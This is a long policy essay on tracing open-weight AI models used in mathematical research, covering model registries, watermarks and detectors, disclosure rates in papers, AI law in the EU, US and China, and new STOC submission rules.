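The case for disclosing the model's full reasoning is weaker. Readers need the proof and its sources, but usually not every abandoned attempt. Jiang and colleagues want evaluators to record the model's configuration, the tools and any human help, because what a result implies about the system depends on these details. A laboratory can provide them, with the summary AGMAI asks for, and keep the full reasoning private. This is a problem when mathematicians suspect, as Buckmaster did, that a model took its main idea from someone's unpublished work. The laboratory could then show the full record to an independent group without publishing it.

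### Where an organisation can still intervene

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control who can query their models, so mathematicians can ask them to limit both distillation and the use of borrowed harnesses. Moonshot and DeepSeek decide whether to publish the weights of their next models. They could at least test those models on open problems first and tell mathematicians what to expect. Hosting companies can set conditions for customers who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves.

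None of these organisations could have stopped Pythagoras-Prover, because its developers used public problems, weights they had already downloaded, and Lean. Once an open-weight model can do research mathematics, a group with similar resources could use that model's proofs to train a smaller one that runs on ordinary computers. Mathematicians could appeal to the group if it published a paper, as Leang and colleagues did, but they might never hear of a group that didn't publish.

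## Whether open-weight models and their use can be traced

Tracking open-weight models can mean finding out which models exist, who is running them, or which model produced a particular proof. Public records are good enough to show which capable models are in circulation. Hosting companies know a lot about their own customers, but nobody has a record of who runs a model privately. No technical method can reliably identify the model behind a proof if the author does not name it, so mathematicians mostly depend on what authors disclose.

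### Which models exist

Developers usually publish open weights on Hugging Face, where each model has a repository, a public page with its files and a description. A crawl for *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that the total grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August, or by more than 2,000 repositories a day.

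According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Hugging Face's record for each model includes the uploader's name, the creation date, the number of downloads, the model's task and a set of tags. Someone who uploads an altered version of another model can also declare which model they started from. Researchers use these declarations to count a model's derivatives.

Hardly anyone uses most of these models. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads, while 1.5%, about 44,000 repositories, account for 99.2% of all downloads. Lambert and Brand (2026) identify a smaller group of about 1,500 mainline models, from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, on which much of the rest depends. Someone looking for open-weight models that might prove new theorems could start with those 1,500 and add the specialised provers.

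Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the downloads of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at over 3 million a month. If each download came from a different person, those people would make up nearly a quarter of the 13 million users that Hugging Face (2026) reported for 2025. Many of the downloads are probably servers fetching the same files again. Download counts can also understate use, since a university could download a model once and copy it to every department. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts only models that were still public when the data were collected, so a withdrawn model would be missing from its figures even if people were still running copies.

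Uploaders may also leave out a model's parent or name the wrong one. Researchers can check by comparing weights, because further training usually changes them only slightly. Casper and colleagues report that such methods have reconstructed a family tree from weights alone. Testing one pair of models takes little computation, but comparing a new upload with every existing repository would take almost 3 million tests. Comparing it with only the 1,500 mainline models would be far quicker and would find most of the important parents.

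These comparisons work less well for models merged from several others, or when someone hides a model's origin. They also miss most distillation, because a model trained on another's answers does not copy its weights. Even if Anthropic and Moonshot cooperated, comparing weights would not show how much Kimi K3 had learned from Claude. Casper and colleagues mention a newer method that needs no access to the weights and might eventually help.

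A mathematical society could therefore keep a useful list of capable open-weight models and test each important new release on a fixed set of problems. The list would miss unpublished models unless a law required their developers to register them.

### Who is running them

A hosting company normally has a customer's account, payment details and the text of each request, so it could tell if a customer had spent a week on the Riemann hypothesis. Some hosts also publish usage totals. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter on 3 August 2026, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Such totals show that people use open-weight models heavily, but each covers only one service and doesn't identify individual users.

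Some use of closed models leaves no log of what the customer asked. Mozilla lists zero data retention, under which a provider stores none of a customer's requests, among the features that providers of closed models offer by default. Where logs exist, mathematicians have good reason to want them kept private, because the logs may contain unpublished ideas. After Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI over his Codex sessions, few mathematicians would welcome hosts searching customers' work for signs of a new proof.

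When users run an open-weight model on their own machines, no one else has a log of their requests. A developer can supply monitoring software with the model, but Casper and colleagues note that users can easily disable it. Licence conditions also give developers no way to identify who breaks them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

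Private use of the largest models is somewhat easier to trace, because few individuals can afford a machine that runs Kimi K3. Cloud companies know who rents such machines from them, though not necessarily what the customers use them for. Smaller provers, such as Pythagoras-Prover-4B, can run on a laptop and leave no comparable trace.

Researchers can still estimate private use with surveys. In Mozilla's 2026 developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models, including 29% who used no closed ones. An anonymous survey of mathematicians could ask whether they run models on their own machines and what for. The answers would not identify particular users, but they would give journals and societies a reasonable idea of how common private use is, which is most of what they need to write general rules.

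### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds to a text as the model writes it. The model produces one token at a time, and often several tokens would be acceptable. In a well-known design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at every step, then slightly favors green tokens. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If each list contains half the vocabulary, about half the tokens in an unmarked text should be green.

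For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the test is

z = (G − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the number of green tokens exceeds the expected half. Suppose a page has 400 tokens and 260 of them are green. The expected number is 200 and the standard deviation is 10, so z = 6. An unmarked page would score that high about one time in a billion.

A formal proof contains much less of this signal. Lean's grammar and the names of existing theorems determine many of the tokens, and changing those would break the proof. If only one token in ten is a free choice, the watermark can influence just 40 tokens on a 400-token page. If 65% of those are green, as on the page above, and half of the other 360 are green by chance, the total is 206 and z = 0.6. More than a quarter of unmarked pages would score at least that high. To reach z = 6, the tester would need a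 hundred times as much text, or 40,000 tokens. Some Lean proofs are longer than that, but they repeat themselves, and a repeated passage adds little evidence because the software divides the vocabulary in the same way each time.

Some mathematical results contain hardly any text. The record that Kimi K3 set on TCSExam is a list of 630 pairs of points, and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a set of three polynomials. Anyone could have written down the same list or polynomials. A watermark marks only the wording, so it is lost when a mathematician explains the argument in their own words. AGMAI advises laboratories to have a model rewrite proofs as conventional papers, which could also remove the watermark if a different model found the proof.

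Testing texts for many models' watermarks at once would produce false alarms. With a threshold of z = 4, about one unmarked text in 32,000 is wrongly flagged by chance. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) counted 6,464 new mathematics papers in July 2026 on arXiv, the site where mathematicians post papers before publication. At that rate, a test for one model's watermark would wrongly flag a paper about every five months. If each of the 1,500 mainline models had its own watermark, testing every paper for all of them would produce about 300 false alarms a month. A stricter threshold would remove most of these but would require longer texts.

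All of this assumes that the watermark is present. The developer of a closed model can add it on its own servers, but people who run an open-weight model themselves control the software that would add it and can leave it out. Developers can instead train a watermark into the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that common alterations to a model can make such marks undetectable. Researchers also lack a standard test of how well watermarks survive realistic combinations of alterations, so a developer that promised a durable watermark would have no agreed way to show that it was durable.

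### Fingerprints and AI-text detectors

A fingerprint identifies a model rather than its text. The developer may train the model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question, or add a faint pattern to its weights. An investigator who suspects that a company is selling a modified copy of Kimi K3 could then ask the company's service the secret question. This is useful for enforcing licences, but tracing a finished proof this way would require access to the model that wrote it, which may be on a stranger's computer.

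AI-text detectors need no cooperation from the model's developer. Their makers train a classifier to score AI-written texts higher than human-written ones, then choose a threshold above which it flags a text. unslop (2026) set its detector's threshold so that it flagged only 0.4% of papers from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. unslop reports that the detector catches 85% of AI-written academic text at that setting. In a sample of 12,750 arXiv papers from all fields, it flagged about a third of the new papers.

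Those error rates are low enough for estimating trends, but relying on the detector to judge one author is risky. Suppose an editor checks 1,000 papers, of which AI wrote 50. The detector would flag about 43 of those 50 and roughly four of the 950 papers written by people, so about one flag in twelve would be false. It would also miss seven or eight AI-written papers. The rates come from the detector's maker and may not hold for pages full of symbols.

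Different methods can also give different results for the same papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) used two methods to count AI-generated physics papers on arXiv. For 2024, one method gave 1,706 papers and the other 737. The counts for 2025 were closer, at 3,108 and 2,756.

Another approach estimates AI use across a whole field from its vocabulary. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) measured how word frequencies shifted across 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They estimated that AI had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science but only up to 9% in mathematics. These figures are inexact because the method sometimes attributes human writing to AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports an estimate of 2.5% for mathematics in November 2022, although ChatGPT came out only on the last day of that month.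 Authors also adapt their vocabulary. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became much less common in abstracts soon after people identified it as a word ChatGPT used often.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would show only who or what wrote the prose. It would flag a paper by a mathematician who found the proof alone and asked ChatGPT to correct the English, but pass one by a mathematician who found the proof with DeepSeek and wrote it up by hand.

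Sometimes no single model or person produces a proof. In *Banach Lattices and Phase Retrieval*, de Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues (2026) describe getting stuck on a problem after making progress. GPT-5.4 suggested a way to prove the main lemma but got most of the details wrong. The mathematicians saw that the strategy was sensible, guided the model through the missing details and had a complete Lean proof in less than 72 hours. They then spent about six weeks extending the result with AI help. No test of the finished text could show who contributed what, but the mathematicians could explain it in a few sentences.

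### What authors disclose

Several researchers have counted disclosures of AI use in papers. Jin and colleagues used a language model to search 32,944 mathematics papers posted to arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 for statements that the authors had used AI. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (2026) reports a similar count for Epoch AI. De Bie read all 152 papers that appeared in classical analysis and representation theory during one week in September for *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026). In other fields, Mohapatra and Pruthi's *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examines papers from two computer science conferences, and *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) covers engineering articles. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers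 declare AI* (2026) reports on a Peking University study of more than 75,000 scientific papers.

| Papers | Share that disclosed AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics on arXiv, March 2026 | 4.75% | Jin and colleagues |
| Mathematics on arXiv, 1–20 August 2026 | 24.14% | Jin and colleagues |
| Mathematics on arXiv, August 2026 | 25% | Abrishami |
| Two areas of mathematics, 14–18 September 2026 | 40% | De Bie |
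| Accepted at the conference EMNLP 2025 | 40% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| Submitted to the conference ICLR 2026 | 64% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| Engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% | *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* |
| Scientific papers since 2023 (AI writing tools only) | 0.1% | Times Higher Education |

Disclosure of AI use in mathematics grew about fivefold in five months. The two August counts agree on the total, but Jin and colleagues put the share crediting AI with a serious contribution at 14% and Abrishami put it at 6%, probably because they defined a serious contribution differently. ICLR and EMNLP both have disclosure policies, which may partly explain their high rates. In engineering, most of the statements come from Elsevier journals, which ask authors for them.

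It is much harder to say how many mathematicians use AI without disclosing it. In De Bie's sample, 53 authors or teams (35%) said they had used AI for the mathematics, 14 said they had used it only for other purposes or not at all, and 85 said nothing. If the statements were accurate, between 35% and 91% of the sample used AI for the mathematics. Among those who made a statement, the share was 79%, but the silent authors probably used it less, because people who have not used AI often see no need to say so. De Bie also thinks 35% is too low.

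Vocabulary-based estimates do not narrow this range. The latest one for mathematics, up to 9%, dates from September 2024 and concerns only wording. Other fields show a wide gap between apparent and disclosed use. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) describes a vocabulary analysis that suggests AI helped write over half of recent astronomy papers and that only a tiny fraction of their authors declared it. That estimate depends on a guess about which words astronomers would have used without language models. The Peking University researchers found that about one in 40 papers suspected of using AI writing tools disclosed it.

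*AI and the research assistant* (2026) helps to explain why the two kinds of evidence differ. Among economics papers whose introductions resembled AI writing, about one in eight disclosed AI use. Among papers that disclosed it, only about one in seven had such an introduction. Most authors who disclosed AI use had used it for data or code, which leaves no trace in the prose. The same will be true of mathematicians who use AI to find a proof but write the paper themselves.

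Disclosures also vary in how clearly they identify the model. Among the 3,575 mathematics papers that disclosed AI use, Jin and colleagues found OpenAI's systems in 60%, Anthropic's in 22%, Google's in 9% and DeepSeek's in 2% (80 papers). These figures suggest that mathematicians rarely use open-weight models, which is unsurprising given how far those models trail closed ones in research. But a developer's name does not show whether the model had open weights. Someone who names DeepSeek may have used only its website, and someone who names OpenAI may have run gpt-oss-120b on their own machine.

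Jin and colleagues also list the 50 oldest problems that AI-assisted papers claimed to settle in full. One paper, on a question that Erdős and Ernst Straus asked in 1977, names gpt-oss-120b alongside three closed models. The list does not make clear how much the open-weight model contributed. Two entries name no AI system, and four name only an agent system, whose underlying model could be open or closed. Some of the authors De Bie emailed refused on principle to identify their model.

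Better disclosure instructions could fix part of this. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had disclosure policies, but none of the four major societies in the field told authors which details to include. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements. In his own statement, he names GPT-5.6 Sol and lists the tasks he gave it, from checking facts to recalling words he had forgotten. De Bie suggests that authors also say which theorem or section each model helped with.

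An author who used an open-weight model can publish the exact version of the weights, the prompts and the model's original output. A reader can then load the same model and calculate how probable that output was, without repeating the whole run. A very low probability would cast doubt on the author's account. This check depends on authors volunteering the information, so it can't detect undisclosed use.

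### Staged release and better tools

Some researchers think developers could make open-weight models easier to monitor by releasing them in stages. A developer would first offer a model to a small group, then perhaps to the public through its own servers, and publish the weights only after seeing how people use it. Özcan and colleagues would make each increase in openness depend on evidence that the risks are manageable. They propose this mainly because of dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, but it would also suit mathematics. For example, before releasing the weights of its next model, Moonshot could let mathematicians try it for three months and report how many open problems it solved.

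Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to give people partial access to a model. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, restrict the model to approved hardware or release it in encrypted form. Each has serious drawbacks. Splitting a model slows it down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Encrypted models are practical only up to tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many. None of these is an open-weight release, because users cannot run the whole model independently. Casper and colleagues therefore treat them as temporary steps, and argue that several imperfect safeguards can together reduce risk substantially.

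The argument against relying on this approach is that developers have little reason to adopt it. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release or methods for tracing models in the documentation of the ten most-downloaded model families released in 2025, one from each of ten organisations. Some developers may have used such methods without reporting them, but Casper and colleagues say companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards. Özcan and colleagues add that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A developer that waited three months might lose users to a rival that did not wait.

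Staged release would clearly help mathematicians learn which models exist, and even a few cooperative developers could give them valuable warning of new abilities. It would help identify who runs a model only until the weights became public. After that, hosts would still have their logs, but no proposed tool would reveal people who run the model privately.

Staged release would not show which model produced a proof either. Better watermarks would help mainly with long texts whose authors had not tried to remove them. They might still be worth having, because people who send journals large numbers of machine-written papers are probably often careless. But a careful author with a short proof could completely conceal the model's role, whether the model was Kimi K3 or GPT-6 Astra.

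## What AI law requires of open-weight developers

Moonshot AI can ignore a request from mathematicians, but it must follow the EU's AI Act if it offers Kimi K3 in Europe. The Act covers developers of general AI models wherever they are based, including those that publish their weights. American law covers fewer of them. California's rules start at ten times the training computation that triggers the EU's strictest rules, New York's have not yet taken effect, and the federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. China mainly regulates AI services that companies offer to the Chinese public. These laws may help a mathematician find out that a model exists, who made it and roughly what data went into it, but they hardly regulate how people use models to prove theorems.

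### The EU's duties and the open-source exemption

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

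The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text with amendments up to July 2026, sets out four basic duties. The provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators, including how it trained and tested the model;
- give information to companies that want to build the model into their products;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

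The provider is usually the developer. If Moonshot uploads a model to Hugging Face, Moonshot rather than Hugging Face is the provider, even though the download is free.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. To qualify for these exemptions, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

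The exemption also requires a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model, although the licence may include proportionate safety restrictions. The permissive licences of DeepSeek and Alibaba should qualify. Kimi K3's licence probably does not, because it requires some large businesses to sign a separate agreement. The European Commission lists separate commercial licences and conditions based on the number of users among the terms that rule out the exemption. Without the exemption, Moonshot would owe all four duties whatever the size of the model.

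The guidelines give the example of a model that can only play chess, which is not general-purpose however much computation was used to train it. By the same reasoning, these rules might not apply to a model that can only write Lean proofs, even though it might be more useful to a mathematician than a much larger chatbot.

### Kimi K3 and the compute threshold

A provider loses the open-source exemption if its model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. For an ordinary model, in which every parameter helps to process every token, the guidelines suggest this estimate:

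training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only some of its parameters. The guidelines do not give a shortcut for such models, but their general method counts the operations that training actually performs. The estimate should therefore use K3's 104 billion active parameters and not its total of 2.8 trillion:

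training compute ≈ 6 × (104 × 10^9) × training tokens = 6.24 × 10^11 × training tokens

K3 would cross the threshold if it was trained on about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot has not said how many tokens it used for K3, but it trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. The guidelines also mention a small model trained on 36 trillion.

| Assumed training tokens | Estimated compute | Compared with 10^25 FLOP |
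|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion, as for Kimi K2 | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3% below |
| 16 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | At the threshold |
| 36 trillion | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | More than twice as high |

K3 is probably above the threshold. It has more than three times as many active parameters as K2, and developers usually train larger models on more data. Computation used for reinforcement learning also counts toward the threshold, as does computation used to generate private training examples, including those the developer discards. But K3 is close enough to the threshold that Moonshot's own figures matter, and the guidelines allow an error of 30% in a provider's estimate.

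Distillation complicates the calculation. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, it should count the computation that produced them, though it could only guess the amount. It does not have to count the far larger amount that Anthropic used to train Claude. A model could therefore gain considerable mathematical ability from a stronger one and stay below the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

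According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The provider must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. Some of these duties last for the model's whole life and are hard to meet when the developer cannot update other people's copies. Özcan and colleagues note that the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act therefore encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release.

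The risks in question are severe. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Moonshot would not have to assess the possibility of hundreds of unreadable proofs, though they would be a serious nuisance to journals.

### Modified models and research models

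Many open-weight provers are built on someone else's model. Under the guidelines, a person who modifies a model counts as a new provider only if the change is significant, which normally means that it used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, and the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

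For Kimi K3, reaching this threshold would take further training on about 5.3 trillion tokens. The Pythagoras-Prover dataset had 800,000 examples. Even if each were 10,000 tokens long, training K3 once on all of them would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a six-hundredth of the compute that would make someone a provider. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Someone could turn K3 into a much better prover and publish it without having any obligations under these rules.

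If someone did exceed the limit, they would have to document only their own changes and new data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified one did too, so whoever modified it would also have to notify the Commission.

The Act does not apply to models, "including their output", developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, under Article 2(6) in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The exclusion is meant to respect the freedom of science, according to the Act's recital, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. A university that builds a prover only for research would have a good case for exclusion. Kimi K3 would not qualify just because a mathematician uses it only for research, since Moonshot made it for many other purposes.

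The Act also leaves out much of the research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Zhang Ying's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary, calls this a structural gap, because some of the summer's most serious incidents involved unreleased models. The guidelines narrow the gap by sometimes requiring notification before training ends and by treating some internal uses as placing a model on the market. But it is unclear how many duties apply to a model that OpenAI uses only to work on open problems. For an open-weight developer, most of the legal duties begin when it publishes the weights, which is also when AGMAI's request to stop such tests probably ceases to apply.

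### State laws in America

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It has no exemption for open weights. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its assessment of the model. The state can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

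By the calculation above, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold. SB 53 also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but K3 probably still falls short. Mistakenly using K3's total parameters would make the estimate 27 times as high and put it over the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers of the largest models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Neither law requires a report when someone uses a model to settle a conjecture.

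Zhang Ying adds that an Illinois law covers both the development and the deployment of models, and that the state laws deal with internal use through risk assessments and annual outside audits. But the main disclosure duties in these laws still begin at deployment, so an Illinois mathematician would learn little from them about a model that a company uses only internally.

### The federal government and the summer's dispute

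The federal government has no comparable binding rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of advanced models to report to the government, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A later order, number 14409, set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August 2026 Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Their letter went to three cabinet secretaries and three White House officials, which suggests that it was unclear who was in charge (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

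Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House's AI framework does not cover open models. Joseph Hoefer, a policy adviser, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The framework is voluntary, so, like AGMAI's advice, it works best with companies that want goodwill.

The administration considered stronger measures against Chinese models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of distilling an American model, according to Noqta, a technology site. NVIDIA's open letter followed eight days later. More than 250 organisations eventually signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

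The signatories argue that restrictions would weaken competition and leave critical technology with a few providers. They also say that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open models. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, supports them, contending that open-weight models are not inherently less secure and that penalising them in the United States would hand leadership in open models to other countries.

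Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models and that many backers want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. This does not make their arguments wrong, and OpenAI signed even though its own market power was in question. But outside researchers can only partly fix an open model, because publishing a safer version does not stop anyone from keeping the unsafe one.

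Özcan and colleagues warn that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, though they do not call for a ban. They add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety, because abilities are improving quickly. The accusation of distillation gave the government another reason to act, since a Chinese company might be giving away abilities that an American one had paid to develop.

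The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that the White House preferred to ban particular models rather than all Chinese open-weight ones. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The debate could resume, because the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly over concerns about AI and data centres.

A ban on Kimi K3 would have made it harder for American mathematicians to rent the model, since US hosting companies would presumably have removed it. It would not have affected existing copies or users in other countries, and some American users might have switched to running the model on private machines, which are harder to monitor. A ban would therefore be a poor way to make AI-assisted mathematics more transparent, whatever its value for security.

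### China's filing rules

Chinese developers matter most here because they make most of the leading open-weight models. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues describe the Measures as focusing mainly on content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on testing for unexpected abilities.

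Under the measures, companies must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if their public services could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes general chatbots, so companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba file the services they offer in China. The internet regulator publishes the names of registered services and their providers. A mathematician can use these lists to find Chinese developers, but a filing for a chatbot does not certify each set of weights that the company uploads abroad.

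The measures also exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese university could therefore use a prover internally without filing it. It is less clear whether the university would have to file if it only published the weights, because the measures regulate services and a downloadable file may not count as one.

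China may adopt stricter rules. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such a law could regulate Moonshot before it publishes a model, which no foreign regulator can easily do. The announcement created no new duty, and nothing in it concerned mathematical research.

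### What a mathematician could learn

| Law | What it could tell an outsider | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | A summary of the training content | In force; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The same, plus the model's name on a list that the Commission must publish | In force, with the same transition period |
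| California's SB 53 | The developer's report on each new model above the threshold | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar information about the largest developers and their safety plans | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal framework | Nothing that an open-weight developer must publish | Voluntary |
| China's Interim Measures | The names of registered services and their providers | In force; broader legislation planned |

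The EU's training-data summary is the most useful disclosure for judging whether a proof is original. It might show that a developer used arXiv papers, but probably not whether they included the particular paper that contained the proof's main idea. Regulators may receive much fuller documentation, but they must keep trade secrets confidential.

The EU's copyright duty does little to ensure that mathematicians get credit for their work. Copyright protects the wording of a paper but not the theorem or method in it, so a model can reuse an idea without citing its author and still comply with copyright law. The stronger authors' rights that the Leiden drafters request from governments would have to go well beyond copyright to solve this problem.

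Since August 2026, the Act has required AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks, although people who run their own weights can leave these out. Article 50 also requires anyone who publishes AI-generated text to disclose that it is AI-generated if its purpose is to inform the public "on matters of public interest". A proof in algebraic geometry is unlikely to count. The rule also does not apply when a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, as would be normal for a journal article.

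None of these laws requires a developer to credit earlier work, report failed attempts or give mathematicians time to prepare for a release. OpenAI could legally have published its 372 results without consulting anyone, and an individual using Kimi K3 could have published their own results the same way.

### Enforcement across borders

Suppose a mathematician in Brazil proves a theorem with Kimi K3, which she rents from an American host. Moonshot, K3's developer, has duties under EU law because it also supplies the model in the EU, and under Chinese law because it runs a public service in China. The American host did not develop K3, so SB 53 and the EU's rules for providers do not normally apply to it. The mathematician has no duties under any of these laws for using the model to find a proof.

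The EU has the strongest formal powers over Moonshot. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order its provider to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine is a serious threat to Alibaba, which has a large international business, but would be much harder to collect from a small company with no property in Europe. A withdrawal order could stop Moonshot from offering K3 in the EU but would not affect existing copies.

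A developer can also try to avoid the European market. If Moonshot clearly prohibited the use of a model in the EU, a European company that built it into a product anyway would become the provider and have to document a model it had not trained. The Commission could then hold a company in Europe responsible, but it would have no such company if a mathematician in Paris downloaded the weights for her own research.

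The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Zhang Ying reports that more than 30 providers received one but that the Commission did not publish the full list, so it is not clear how many of them were open-weight developers. The best-known inquiries since then concern safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the incidents the first test of the rules.

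The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain that the EU should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Pour Demain and other groups also wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Kimi K3 is an example, because its status depends on a token count that only Moonshot knows. But open weights make one part of supervision easier, because the AI Office can download K3 and test its abilities without asking Moonshot for access. It could use the results to designate the model even if Moonshot never reported its training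 compute.

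## Rules that apply to the paper and the proof, whatever the model

A mathematician who proves a theorem with Kimi K3 has few legal duties, but she probably wants people to publish the proof, cite it and perhaps hire her. Conferences, archives and universities can set their own conditions without knowing which model she used. In 2026 some of them limited how many papers a person can submit, or asked for evidence that authors understand their work. A proof checker such as Lean can also test the argument, whoever submitted it. These controls apply equally to someone running downloaded weights and an employee of OpenAI. But some create so much work for reviewers that they may become unworkable if the number of papers rises further.

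### STOC's five rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, a field whose papers consist largely of proofs. It received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers of the 2027 conference expected 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more if they did nothing. Submissions had just grown by 50% and 66% at two other theory conferences. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had received 60,000, three times as many as a year before. The organisers also worried that speakers might be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers, because AI has made it much easier to solve an important problem without understanding it.

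The programme committee, whose 99 members choose the papers, voted for the rules below as an experiment after intense debates. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, raised several of the problems the rules create for honest authors in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

| Rule for STOC 2027 | Cost of breaking it | Cost to an honest author |
|---|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | Probably rejection of the extra papers | Students of a prolific supervisor may have to compete for the five places |
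| Authors are human and named | A bad paper harms the author's own reputation | Reviewers may favour famous names, which STOC had hidden since 2023 |
| Every submission is public | Everyone can see an error or a copied idea | Rivals can read preliminary results and build on them |
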